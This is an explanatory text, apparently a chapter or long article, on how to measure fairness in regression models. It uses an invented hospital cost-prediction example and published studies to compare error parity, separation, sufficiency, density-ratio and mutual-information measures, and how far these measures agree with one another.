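Measuring errors as percentages can also change which group has the larger error. An average error of $1,200 is 6% for patients who cost $20,000, while an average error of $800 is 10% for patients who cost $8,000. But percentage errors can become very large when true values are small. Predicting $500 for a patient who costs $10 is an error of 4,900%, and a few such patients can dominate the average.

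With more than two groups, an auditor has to combine several gaps. Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* that researchers have not agreed how to do this, and they compare three methods. Suppose that three groups of 9,000, 900 and 100 patients have errors that are $100, $200 and $900 worse than a reference group's. Weighting by population gives an average gap of $117, which barely reflects the smallest group's gap. Weighting the groups equally gives $400, and taking the maximum gives $900.

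All these measures also depend on the true values being fair. In *Normalise for Fairness*, Mohamed and Schuller (2022) studied 10,000 short videos of people talking. Crowd workers had compared the speakers' personalities and suitability for a job interview, and their judgements tended to favour women and White speakers. A model trained on these judgements was about equally accurate for men and women (91.6% and 91.8%, where 100% means no error). But accuracy here meant agreement with the same judgements, so a model could score 100% by copying the workers' bias.

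Mohamed and Schuller then adjusted the training scores so that every racial group had the same average and spread. The correlation between being African-American and the predicted interview score shrank from −0.13 to −0.06. Yet the accuracy gap between Asian and White speakers grew from 0.92 to 1.27 percentage points. (Only 48 of the 2,000 test videos showed Asian speakers, so this gap is uncertain.)

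### When one group is harder to predict

Measuring a gap in error doesn't identify its cause. Suppose patients in group B of the hospital model see doctors less often, so their records contain less information. The best possible model then explains only 40% of the variance in their costs instead of 60%. Their errors still average zero, but the standard deviation rises from about $1,265 to $1,549. The mean absolute error is about $1,236 in group B, compared with $1,009 in group A.

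Suppose instead that both groups' records are equally good, but the developers trained the model on too few patients from group B. The model again explains only 40% of the variance in that group. The errors can have the same distribution as before, so comparing errors cannot distinguish the two cases. The hospital needs better records in the first case and a better model in the second.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's average squared error into three parts. *Noise* is the error that would remain even with the best possible model for the available data. *Bias* arises when a type of model suits a group poorly, as when a straight line has to fit a curve. *Variance* here means the error that comes from the luck of which people were in the training data. The gap between groups splits in the same way:

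gap in squared error = gap in noise + gap in bias + gap in variance.

Chen and colleagues proved that if the noise differs between groups, closing the gap requires either new information or added bias or variance. With the data it has, the hospital can close the gap only by making some people's predictions less accurate than they could be.

Collecting more data can sometimes close a gap in prediction error between groups. When Chen and colleagues predicted book ratings from the text of reviews, the average squared error was 0.224 for male authors and 0.358 for female authors. They found that more data on the less represented gender might eliminate the gap.

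One way to allow for unequal noise is to subtract each group's lowest achievable loss from its actual loss. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) uses this *excess loss* to compare groups whose records contain different medical tests. In the hospital example, group B's excess squared error is zero if its records contain too little information for better predictions, and 800,000 if the model uses those records poorly.

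However, the lowest achievable loss is hard to estimate. Chen and colleagues tried three methods on the Adult income data, and their upper limits on the noise for men were 4%, 19% and 29%. Excess loss also leaves out error caused by a hospital keeping worse records on one group. Patients in that group get worse predictions even though they have no excess error, so an auditor should report the ordinary gap as well. Comparing two models on the same patients is easier, because the noise is the same for both and cancels out.

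### Equal noise can still produce a gap

*Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2019) explains how a regression model can disadvantage one group even if the data are equally noisy for everyone. Noise in the data pulls the model's predictions toward the overall average, so the model tends to underpredict for a group with high true values and overpredict for a group with low ones.

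Suppose the hospital removes group membership from its model and uses only a noisy estimate of each patient's cost. The noise has a standard deviation of about $1,683 in both groups. The best-fitting straight line for predicting cost from this estimate has a slope of 0.6, so a patient whose estimate is $1,000 above the overall average of $9,500 gets a prediction only $600 above it. Predictions average $9,800 in group A and $9,200 in group B, while true costs average $10,000 and $9,000. The mean error is −$200 in group A and $200 in group B, a gap of $400.

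The squared errors are equal because the groups have the same size and spread. Khani and Liang show that the mean-error gap depends on the difference in the groups' averages, while the squared-error gap depends on differences in their spreads and sizes. This example contradicts Chi and colleagues' claim that minimising overall error inevitably produces a squared-error gap when the groups' outcomes have different distributions.

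Putting group membership back into the model would remove the gap in mean error. But two patients with the same estimate would then get predictions about $415 apart because they belong to different groups.

### Closing the gap by making predictions worse

If group B's records are thin, the hospital could close the squared-error gap without helping anybody, by adding random amounts to group A's predictions. If those amounts had an average of zero and a standard deviation of about $894, the average squared error would be 2,400,000 in both groups.

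This would hurt group B, because the random amounts would push more of group A's predictions to the top of the list. If the hospital still referred only the top 3% of patients, the share of group B it referred would fall from about 0.32% to 0.13%.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this *levelling down* in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, meaning that one group is made worse off when another group's gain doesn't require it. They blame measuring fairness only as a difference between groups. After examining philosophical and legal defences of levelling down, they conclude that it can rarely be justified in practice and propose minimum standards for every group instead.

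In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) found an example with real data by predicting hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the four seasons as groups. Compared with a model that minimised the worst season's error, a model with equal errors was less accurate in autumn and winter and no more accurate in spring or summer. The same thing happened where discrimination is a concern, with COMPAS data on whether defendants reoffended. Equalising errors gave every group an error rate of 38% to 39%, while another model kept every group at about 32.5% or below.

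### Limits on the worst group's error

Bounded group loss gives the hospital no reason to worsen group A's predictions when both groups already meet the ceiling, as they do when it is set at an average squared error of 2,400,000. If the ceiling were 2,000,000, no model could meet it for group B using that group's limited records. Agarwal and colleagues treat such a failure as a sign that developers need more data on the group or more informative data about its members.

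*Minimax fairness* dispenses with a fixed ceiling and chooses the model whose worst group has the lowest possible loss:

minimise, over all available models, the largest E_g(loss).

Diana and colleagues find this model by training an ordinary model, then repeatedly giving more weight to the groups with the largest errors and retraining. The final system picks one of the resulting models at random for each prediction. In theory, no group's average error is then higher than it would be under the best model with equal errors across groups.

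With three or more groups, several models may tie on the highest group error but have very different errors on the other groups. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) breaks the tie by minimising the second-highest error, then the third-highest, and so on.

Hu and colleagues try to avoid levelling down in another way, by penalising only groups whose errors exceed the best group's. Their penalty is the square of the largest such difference, which is the gap between the worst and best groups. Used as a measure, however, it would still fall to zero if the best group's predictions became as bad as the worst group's.

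A ceiling on group error still allows large gaps below it. Someone also has to choose the ceiling, although a few fields have official limits. The most useful report would give each group's error in dollars next to the gap, so that readers could see whether the gap shrank because one group's error fell or because the other's rose.

### Intersectional Divergence

A group's average error also doesn't show the outcome levels at which its errors occur. Elzayn and Goldin show that, with numeric outcomes, a more accurate model can have more total unfairness as they measure it. The effect depends on whether errors shrink most at outcome levels where the disadvantaged group is common or where it is rare.

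*Intersectional Divergence* (Germino, Moniz and Chawla, 2025) proposes a measure, ID, that gives more weight to errors on important outcomes. Each true value gets a relevance between 0 and 1, preferably from an expert. Otherwise, a default formula gives high relevance to extreme values and low relevance to those near the median. Let MSE_g(t) be the average squared error among members of group g whose relevance is at least t. Then

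ID = ∫₀¹ [max over g of MSE_g(t) − min over g of MSE_g(t)] dt.

Suppose half the patients in each group have ordinary costs, with a relevance of 0.5, and half have high costs, with a relevance of 1. Every error in group A is $1,000 for ordinary-cost patients and $500 for high-cost ones, and group B has the reverse. Both groups have a mean absolute error of $750 and a mean squared error of 625,000. For t up to 0.5, all patients count and the gap is zero. Above 0.5, only high-cost patients count, and the gap is 1,000,000 − 250,000 = 750,000. ID is half of that, 375,000.

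The choice of relevance also determines whose harm counts. Germino and colleagues give the example of a financial firm that loses more when it mistakes high-risk clients for low-risk ones. Giving those errors more weight measures the firm's losses, but the clients may benefit from the mistake.

The groups in ID are combinations of attributes, such as Black or Hispanic women. Comparisons by race alone can be misleading, as the mean absolute errors of ordinary models show:

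| Prediction | People | White, or neither Black nor Hispanic | Other racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | All | $22,203 | $17,505 |
| Income | Men | $29,277 | $19,707 |
| Income | Women | $15,337 | $15,859 |
| COMPAS score | All | 0.289 | 0.286 |
| COMPAS score | Men | 0.290 | 0.294 |
| COMPAS score | Women | 0.287 | 0.252 |

The racial gap in income errors is almost entirely among men. For COMPAS scores, the overall gap is close to zero partly because the gaps for men and women are in opposite directions. A larger error needn't mean worse treatment, since men who are neither Black nor Hispanic may have larger income errors in dollars because they earn more.

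Looking at the important outcomes revealed a different problem in the income data. The model never predicted more than $150,000 for Black or Hispanic men, or for women who were neither Black nor Hispanic, although some people in each group earned more than that.

Combining attributes soon produces many small groups, and an extreme result in any one of them can raise ID. Germino and colleagues acknowledge that the number of groups is the main challenge for their method.

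They also built IDBoost, a model that aims to reduce the errors of every group except the best-served one. They tested it on four datasets, splitting each into training and test data 20 times. The table compares the version that gives equal weight to fairness and accuracy with an ordinary model that minimises squared error:

| Prediction | ID, ordinary model | ID, IDBoost | Mean squared error, ordinary model | Mean squared error, IDBoost |
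|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime in US communities | 28.7 | 17.6 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Law students' undergraduate grades | 130 | 148 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Income | 8.87 trillion | 7.78 trillion | 1.27 billion | 1.55 billion |
| COMPAS score | 177 | 96 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

IDBoost had the best average rank on ID among 13 models, but its average squared error was higher than the ordinary model's on all four datasets. On the law students' grades, its ID was higher too, though the scores varied so much between splits that this difference may be chance. (The crime data have only one protected attribute, so they don't test combined groups.)

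ID doesn't prevent levelling down. On the crime data, a version of IDBoost that gives all the weight to fairness lowered ID from 28.7 to 19.0 but raised the average squared error from 0.02 to 0.11. The gap in absolute error grew from 0.06 to 0.10, so the predictions became less fair by that measure.

Some of the published scores are larger than the formula allows. The crime data have about 400 test communities, so an average squared error of 0.02 means the squared errors add up to about 8, and no group's average could reach 28.7. The income scores fail the same check. Dividing all the scores by 1,000 would make them plausible, so the software may have added up the gaps at about 1,000 values of t instead of averaging them.

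The scores in the trillions come from the income data, a US survey called NLSY79, and are in squared dollars. Recording income in thousands of dollars would turn 8.87 trillion into 8.87 million without changing any predictions. The score also can't be compared with the 177 for COMPAS, so Germino and colleagues averaged ranks across the datasets.

Taking the square root doesn't give a usable gap in dollars either. The root of 8.87 trillion is about $3 million, but the average error in the data is around $20,000. If the score is 1,000 times too large, the root is about $94,000. That still isn't the difference between two groups' typical errors, because typical errors of $34,000 and $100,000 would produce it, and so would errors of $176,000 and $200,000.

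## Comparing people with the same true value or the same prediction

A group's average error mixes patients who cost $3,000 with patients who cost $40,000. Separation requires a finer comparison, among patients with the same true cost, and sufficiency requires one among patients with the same prediction. Exact matches are rare, so an auditor has to approximate.

### Why bands of similar costs mislead

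The invented hospital model shows how far off a rough check can be, because algebra gives its exact separation gap. The model explains only 60% of the variance in cost within each group, so it pulls each patient's prediction towards the group's average. Among patients in group g who turn out to cost y, predictions average

0.6 × y + 0.4 × (average cost in group g).

For patients who cost $12,000, the average prediction is $11,200 in group A and $10,800 in group B. The gap is (1 − 0.6) × $1,000 = $400 at every true cost. It also affects who gets help, since among patients who cost $12,000, about 8% in group A but only 4% in group B have predictions above the cut-off of about $12,560 for automatic referral.

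An auditor who doesn't know the algebra might pool patients with similar costs:

| True costs of the patients compared | Gap in average predictions |
|---|---|
| Exactly $12,000 | $400 |
| $11,000 to $13,000 | about $445 |
| $10,000 to $14,000 | about $540 |
| Any cost | $1,000 |

Wide bands exaggerate the gap because group A's patients still cost more on average within each band. Narrow bands contain too few people to measure the gap reliably. With 1,000 patients per group, a band $100 wide around $12,000 would hold about 12 patients from group A and six from group B, and chance alone would typically move the gap by nearly $500.

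### Guessing the group

Steinberg and colleagues avoid bands by training a second model, a classifier, to guess a person's group from the prediction, rather than estimating how common the prediction is in each group. Suppose 74% of patients with predictions near $12,000 belong to group A. If the groups are the same size, such predictions are about 74/26, or 2.8, times as common in group A as in group B.

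This is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(Ŷ | G = A) / P(Ŷ | G = B) = [P(G = A | Ŷ) / P(G = B | Ŷ)] × [P(G = B) / P(G = A)].

The left side is a ratio of densities, which are hard to estimate, but we can compute the right side from just the classifier's output and the group sizes.

For separation and sufficiency, the auditor trains more classifiers on different information. For a patient with both a true cost and a prediction of $12,000, perfect classifiers would give:

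| Information used | Probability of group A | Odds of A against B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.00 |
| True cost | 65% | 1.87 |
| Prediction | 74% | 2.83 |
| True cost and prediction | 74% | 2.83 |

For independence, the ratio is 2.83/1.00, or 2.83. For separation, it is 2.83/1.87, or about 1.52, because the prediction gives the auditor information about the group that the true cost doesn't. For sufficiency, it is 2.83/2.83, or 1, because the true cost adds no information about the group once the auditor knows the prediction.

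Steinberg and colleagues average these ratios over everyone in the data, and an average of 1 counts as fair. For the whole hospital model, the averages would be about 1.26 for independence, 1.09 for separation and 1.00 for sufficiency.

The average ratio has no upper limit, so it is hard to tell how bad a score of 3 is. Ratios above and below 1 can also cancel out, and Steinberg and colleagues found that a clearly unfair model could look fair for this reason. The method compares two groups at a time, so five groups need ten ratios. (The estimates can also be unstable, since one person with a tiny probability in the denominator can dominate the average.)

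A more basic weakness is that the result depends on how good the classifier is. If it guesses groups badly, the model may be fair or the classifier may be poor, and Steinberg and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which. A company auditing its own model could therefore get a good score by using a weak classifier.

### Mutual information

The same classifiers can produce a score from 0 to 1. *Entropy*, written H, measures uncertainty. With two equally likely groups, it is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. For a patient with a prediction of $12,000, the odds of 74 to 26 leave about 0.83 bits. *Mutual information* is the average reduction in entropy, and Steinberg and colleagues divide it by the entropy at the start:

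- Independence: (H[G] − H[G | Ŷ]) / H[G]
- Separation: (H[G | Y] − H[G | Y, Ŷ]) / H[G | Y]
- Sufficiency: (H[G | Ŷ] − H[G | Y, Ŷ]) / H[G | Ŷ]

The hospital model scores about 0.07, 0.03 and 0. The separation score of 0.03 means that if an auditor already knows a patient's true cost, learning the prediction removes 3% of the remaining uncertainty about the patient's group.

Steinberg and colleagues tried the scores on simulated data for 1,000 people:

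| Difference between the groups | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Average prediction | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Average true value | about 0 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Spread of predictions | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

The last row is the best argument for the method, because comparing average predictions would miss a difference in spread. Steinberg and colleagues also found mutual information more stable and easier to interpret than the average ratio.

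Like the KS distance, the independence score ignores the size of a gap in dollars, so a $1 difference in price that reveals everyone's sex gives a score of 1, the maximum. The score also doesn't show which group is worse off.

Developers can also use mutual information to train fairer models, but they must then refit the classifier at every step of training. *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information* (Steinberg, Reid and colleagues, 2020) speeds this up with a classifier whose weights come directly from a formula. The paper also connects the method to older work on test bias. If group, prediction and outcome jointly follow a normal distribution, Cleary's and Darlington's rules about correlations are simplified versions of the same three criteria.

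### Maximal correlation

An ordinary correlation can be zero even when one quantity completely determines another. Suppose an insurer charges drivers $500 at age 50, plus $20 for every year they are older or younger. If drivers' ages are spread evenly from 20 to 80, the correlation between age and premium is zero, although drivers aged 20 and 80 pay $600 more than drivers aged 50.

*Maximal correlation*, also called Rényi correlation, solves this by allowing both quantities to be transformed in any way before they are correlated:

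max over all functions f and g of correlation(f(Ŷ), g(G)).

Here the auditor could replace each driver's age with its distance from 50, which gives a correlation of 1. *Rényi Fair Inference* (2019) explains that maximal correlation is 0 only if the two quantities are independent, and 1 if they are strictly dependent. When they are jointly normal, it equals the absolute value of the ordinary correlation, according to *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (2022).

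For the hospital model, it is about 0.31. Like mutual information, this number has no units and no sign. It is also hard to calculate because nobody can try every function. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) reports that there is no known way to estimate it accurately for an attribute such as age.

### Pairs of people

Comparing people in pairs, as with the eight patients earlier, avoids estimating densities. For pairs with one person from each group, Narasimhan and colleagues require the model to get the order right equally often, whichever group's member has the higher true value:

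P(Ŷ_A > Ŷ_B | Y_A > Y_B) = P(Ŷ_B > Ŷ_A | Y_B > Y_A).

Given one patient from each group, the hospital model ranks the more expensive patient first about 87% of the time when that patient is from group A, but only 67% of the time when that patient is from group B. It therefore puts the wrong patient first in a third of the pairs where group B's patient costs more.

But this isn't quite a measure of separation. The previous section described a version of the model that ignored group membership and used one noisy estimate of each patient's cost. That version satisfies separation exactly, because patients with the same true cost have the same chance of any given prediction, whichever group they are in. Its two rates still differ, at about 81% and 75%. When group B's patient costs more, the difference in cost tends to be smaller, so the pair is harder to put in order.

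Narasimhan and colleagues trained models to keep the two rates close. In data on law students' grades, this training cut the gap between men and women from 0.30 to 0.02, while the average squared error rose only from 0.142 to 0.143. In data on crime rates, they compared communities by their share of Black residents. The gap fell from 0.33 to 0.03, but the average squared error rose by a third, from 0.021 to 0.028.

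### Calibration by group

Sufficiency has a simpler check, *calibration by group*. Obermeyer and colleagues used it for the real hospital tool, comparing the average true value of Black and White patients with the same score:

E(Y | Ŷ = ŷ, G = Black) = E(Y | Ŷ = ŷ, G = White).

One study sorted patients by score percentile and compared the groups' costs and illnesses at each level. The difference is in dollars or number of illnesses, and its sign shows which group has greater needs than its scores suggest.

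This check also relies on bands. In the invented model, patients with the same prediction have the same average cost in both groups. Yet among everyone with a prediction between $10,000 and $14,000, group A's patients cost about $280 more on average, because their predictions within the band tend to be higher. Hospitals with many patients can reduce this gap by using narrower bands. Like other comparisons of averages, the check can miss a difference in spread.

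### Age and other continuous attributes

Most of these methods assume that people fall into a few groups. Age is continuous, so auditors often divide it into bands, such as under 40 and over 40. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that narrow bands contain too few people for reliable statistics, while broad ones treat everyone inside them as the same. The choice of dividing line can also cause unfairness.

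The same thing happens with race in data on places. Steinberg and colleagues put every community that was more than 50% Black into one group, so a community that was 51% Black counted the same as one that was 95% Black. *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (Störck, Hinder and Hammer, 2026) contrasts this grouping with social science, where researchers commonly use the percentage itself.

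The pairwise measure is easy to adapt. The auditor compares how often the model orders a pair of people correctly when the older person has the higher true value with how often it does so when the younger person does.

Adapting mutual information takes more work. Xi and Yu, who published *FairReweighing* in 2025, replace the classifiers with two linear regressions that predict age. One uses only the true value, and the other also uses the model's prediction. If the errors follow a normal distribution, their separation score simplifies to

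log(typical error using the true value ÷ typical error using both).

Suppose we can estimate age to within about 12 years from the true value alone, and to within 10 years once we add the model's prediction. The score is then log(12/10), or 0.18. A score of 0 means the model's prediction doesn't improve the estimate of age.

In the crime data, with the share of Black residents as the attribute, an ordinary model scored 0.205. This means that adding the model's predictions to the true crime rates reduced the error in guessing a community's racial make-up by roughly 19%. After Xi and Yu gave more weight to under-represented combinations of race and crime rate in the training data, the score fell to 0.011 and the model's average squared error rose from 0.020 to 0.024.

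One published formula uses the model's prediction where the definition calls for the true value, so as written it would measure sufficiency instead of separation. This is probably a mistake in the text, because the published scores rise and fall with Steinberg and colleagues' separation scores.

A linear regression can also miss unfairness. If an insurer overcharged both young and old drivers compared with middle-aged drivers who had the same claims, premiums would barely help a linear regression predict age. The pairwise measure can miss this too, because unfairness to the young and to the old can cancel out.

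Störck and colleagues describe another option, *generalized demographic parity*, which compares the average prediction at each age with the overall average. For the insurer that charges more the further a driver is from 50, the average difference is $150. This measure gives a result in dollars and detects the pattern, but it measures only independence.

| Measure | Criterion | Works with age as a number | Shows who is worse off |
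|---|---|---|---|
| Average density ratio | All three | No | No |
| Mutual information | All three | Yes for separation, using Xi and Yu's regressions | No |
| Maximal correlation | Independence | Yes, but hard to estimate | No |
| Pairwise rates | Close to separation | Yes | Yes, if the pattern runs one way |
| Calibration by group | Sufficiency, for averages | Only in bands | Yes |
| Generalized demographic parity | Independence, for averages | Yes | No |

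*Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) criticises measures of overall dependence because they don't identify which people are affected. Plotting average predictions or errors against age would often be more useful than computing another score.

Some researchers instead ask how a prediction would change if a person's protected attribute were different. For age, this means comparing predictions at many ages, which *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) calls impractical.

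### Why the criteria conflict

Three versions of the hospital model show what happens when developers try to satisfy different criteria. Besides the original, they are the version with equalised predictions, from the section on gaps in predictions, and the version that ignores group membership. Each figure is group A's average minus group B's:

| Version | Predictions | Predictions at the same true cost | True costs at the same prediction | Errors |
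|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $1,000 | $400 | $0 | $0 |
| Equalised predictions | $0 | −$600 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| No group membership | $600 | $0 | about $415 | −$400 |

An auditor could find the original model perfectly fair or unfair by $1,000, depending on the measure. Equalising predictions reverses the separation gap, so a patient in group A gets a prediction that is, on average, $600 lower than that of a patient in group B whose care costs the same.

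Part of the conflict is simple arithmetic. A prediction is the true value plus the error, so

gap in predictions = gap in true values + gap in errors.

Group A costs $1,000 more on average, so the gaps in predictions and errors can't both be zero.

The conflicts between the three main criteria apply to numbers as well as to yes-or-no outcomes, with one exception:

- **Independence and sufficiency** can't both hold if the groups' true values differ. If both groups had the same distribution of predictions, and the same distribution of true values at each prediction, their true values would have to match overall.
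- **Separation and sufficiency** can't both hold either, provided that every combination of prediction and true value can occur. Under sufficiency, the probability that a person belongs to group A depends only on the prediction. Under separation, it depends only on the true value. Both can be true only if the probability is the same for everyone, in which case true values don't differ between groups. A perfect model escapes because its predictions always equal the true values.
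- **Independence and separation** usually conflict, but numeric outcomes allow exceptions. Suppose half of group A costs $8,000 and half costs $12,000, while everyone in group B costs $10,000. A model predicts $9,000 for the $8,000 patients and $11,000 for the $12,000 patients, and picks one of those two predictions at random for the $10,000 patients. It satisfies both criteria, even though the groups' costs differ and its predictions are informative. With a yes-or-no outcome, this could happen only if the outcome rates were equal or the predictions were useless.

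Real data are unlikely to balance so neatly. Störck and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that fairness criteria can be incompatible, and conclude that designers have to choose between them.

Developers who aim only for accuracy have often made that choice already. If a model predicts the average true value of people with the same recorded characteristics, including their group, its predictions are calibrated in every group. For example, Steinberg and colleagues' most accurate model of the crime data almost satisfied sufficiency, but it predicted more violent crime in Black communities than in other communities with the same recorded crime rate. As they trained the model to reduce this separation gap, its errors grew and it no longer satisfied sufficiency.

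### Does error parity mean equal opportunity?

Gursoy and Kakadiaris divide fairness measures into equal outcome (independence) and equal opportunity, which they define as separation. They infer that equal opportunity relates more to prediction errors, which error parity compares.

A model can satisfy separation without having the same distribution of errors in both groups, and vice versa. The original hospital model has the same error distribution in both groups but a separation gap of $400. The version that ignores group membership satisfies separation, but its errors average $400 lower in group A.

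Errors at particular costs show why the original passes:

| True cost | Average error, group A | Average error, group B |
|---|---|---|
| $7,000 | $1,200 | $800 |
| $12,000 | −$800 | −$1,200 |

Among patients with the same actual cost, those in group B get predictions $400 lower. But group B has more low-cost patients, whose costs the model tends to overpredict, and this exactly offsets the $400. An auditor who compares the groups' average errors therefore finds no difference.

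Error parity and separation are the same if a model's errors are unrelated to the true value, as when its predictions are the true cost plus random noise. The errors of the most accurate model that imperfect records allow do depend on the true cost, because it underpredicts unusually high costs and overpredicts unusually low ones. Its errors are more likely to be unrelated to its predictions, as they are in the hospital model. Error parity is then the same as sufficiency.

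Gursoy and Kakadiaris's test is still useful, but passing it doesn't show that equally expensive patients have the same chance of getting a nurse. A hospital that wants to promise equal chances has to measure separation.

### When the recorded true value is wrong

Errors in the recorded true values can hide unfairness. If group B's patients cost $1,000 less only because they get too little treatment, the care each of them needed would have cost $1,000 more than recorded. Using those higher costs as the true values raises the separation gap from $400 to $1,000 and the sufficiency and error gaps from zero to $1,000.

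The commercial tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had this problem because it predicted cost instead of sickness. Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score, as well as worse blood pressure and blood sugar. Earlier research had linked differences of these sizes to differences in death rates of about 8% for blood pressure and 30% for blood sugar.

Checking independence, which doesn't use true values, wouldn't have helped. Black patients' average score was at the 52nd percentile and White patients' was at the 50th, so the tool might even have seemed to favour Black patients slightly. But Black patients averaged 1.9 active chronic illnesses, and White patients averaged 1.2.

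To see how much the choice of target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, without using race. They then looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3%:

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs captured | Share of all active chronic conditions captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
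| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while the models differed much less in what they captured. Doctors, who made the final enrolment decisions for most patients, corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

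The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced cost with an index that combined predictions of cost and health, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 they were planning to build the improvements into a future version.

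*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes the question of whether a model's target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' health or needs. But *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reports that there is still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether health models in use are biased.

Xi and Yu argue that experts in the field, not AI developers, are responsible for deciding whether the recorded true values are fair. Experts know more about what the records leave out, but it was the developers of the hospital tool who chose to predict cost.

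## Whether different measures agree, and how much sampling error distorts them

Two auditors can disagree about which of two models is fairer even when the true values are reliable. They may have picked different measures of the same criterion, computed the same measure with different software, or drawn different samples of people.

### Ranking 22 models

Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2024), in *On the Consistency of Fairness Measurement Methods for Regression Tasks*, trained 22 models on each of three datasets. The models predicted law students' grades, violent crime rates in US communities and the cost of people's medical insurance. The protected attribute was race for grades and crime, and gender for insurance. The researchers scored every model with four published methods for independence and two for separation, then checked how closely the scores were correlated:

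| Criterion | Methods compared | Grades | Crime | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Gap in pass rates at every cut-off, and KS distance | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Independence | KS distance and maximal correlation | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Independence | KS distance and average density ratio | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Independence | Maximal correlation and average density ratio | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
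| Separation | Average density ratio and a method based on maximal correlation | 0.83 | 0.50 | −0.31 |

The agreement in the top row is expected because, with two groups, the pass-rate method of Agarwal and colleagues gives a fixed multiple of the KS distance. The two measures should therefore rank any set of models identically, apart from rounding.

A negative correlation means that models that look fairer by one method tend to look less fair by the other. Suppose a hospital compares two randomly chosen models to see which is fairer. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, the two separation methods give the same answer about 81% of the time when their correlation is 0.83, and 67% of the time when it is 0.50. At −0.31, they agree only about 40% of the time, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

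With only 22 models, the correlation of −0.31 could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.65 to 0.13, so the study doesn't show that the methods rank insurance models in reverse. But even at the top of that interval, the methods would agree only 54% of the time. The insurance data cover only about 1,300 people, so if the models treat men and women similarly, sampling error may determine much of the ranking.

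### Changing only the classifier

The same researchers studied the density-ratio method further in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness*. This method uses a classifier to predict each person's group. They kept the datasets and the formula but replaced the original logistic regression classifier.

Ridge and lasso versions, which add a penalty for large coefficients, ranked the models in almost the same order as the original. Correlations between the three versions ranged from 0.87 to 1.00 for every criterion and dataset. This is unsurprising because the classifier has only one or two inputs, so the penalty has few coefficients to shrink.

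The researchers also tried two kernel versions, which can fit curves. For sufficiency, the rankings from the Gaussian and polynomial kernels had correlations of −0.66 for grades, −0.42 for crime and −0.70 for insurance. At −0.70, the two versions would rank roughly three in every four pairs of models in opposite orders. Replacing the classifier with a least-squares method didn't improve agreement either. For sufficiency, its correlations with the logistic version were −0.45, −0.45 and −0.12.

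The explanation offered is that some classifiers are almost certain of some people's group. If the groups are the same size and a classifier's probability rises from 0.9990 to 0.9999, the ratio for that person jumps from 999 to 9,999. In the crime data, the logistic classifier gave 112 communities a probability above 0.999 for one of the models. That model's independence score, for which 1 is fair, depended heavily on where the researchers capped the probabilities:

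| Highest probability allowed | Independence score |
|---|---|
| No cap | 79.78 |
| 0.999 | 46.17 |
| 0.99 | 8.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 |

To test the explanation, the researchers made 40 synthetic datasets of 1,000 points each, split evenly between two groups. Both groups followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Their averages were equal in the first dataset, and the gap grew by 0.1 each time until it reached 3.9. Because the researchers had chosen the distributions, they could calculate the true independence score and compare each version's ranking with the correct one:

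| Gap between averages | Logistic | Gaussian kernel | Polynomial kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 1 to 1.9 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 2 to 2.9 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| 3 to 3.9 | 0.96 | 0.85 | −0.21 |

This test favours logistic regression, which assumes that the logarithm of the odds is a straight line. That is true for two bell curves with the same spread, but real predictions may not have that shape.

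The average ratio is also hard for any classifier to estimate. In these datasets its true value is (1 + e^(d²))/2, where d is the gap. This is about 1.9 when d is 1 and about two million when d is 3.9. At the larger gap, half of the average comes from people more than 3.9 standard deviations above their own group's average, and only about 2% of samples of 500 would contain such a person.

Capping probabilities at 0.99 made the versions agree again in the datasets with the largest gaps, where the correlation between the two kernel versions rose from −0.35 to 0.95. On the real data, the same cap sometimes improved agreement, sometimes made no difference and sometimes reduced it, so extreme probabilities can't fully explain the disagreement.

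### Different quantities or bad estimates

Two measures can disagree even when both are calculated perfectly. When the spread of group B's predictions changed in the hospital model, which version was least fair depended on whether unfairness was measured by KS distance or Wasserstein distance. Both results were correct because the two distances measure different things. The disagreement can be settled by deciding which harm matters, but not by collecting more data.

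Unlike the other measures, the kernel versions all estimate the same ratio, so if they rank two models in opposite orders, at least one version is wrong. An auditor can try to find out which by testing them on simulated data that resemble the real predictions and have a known answer.

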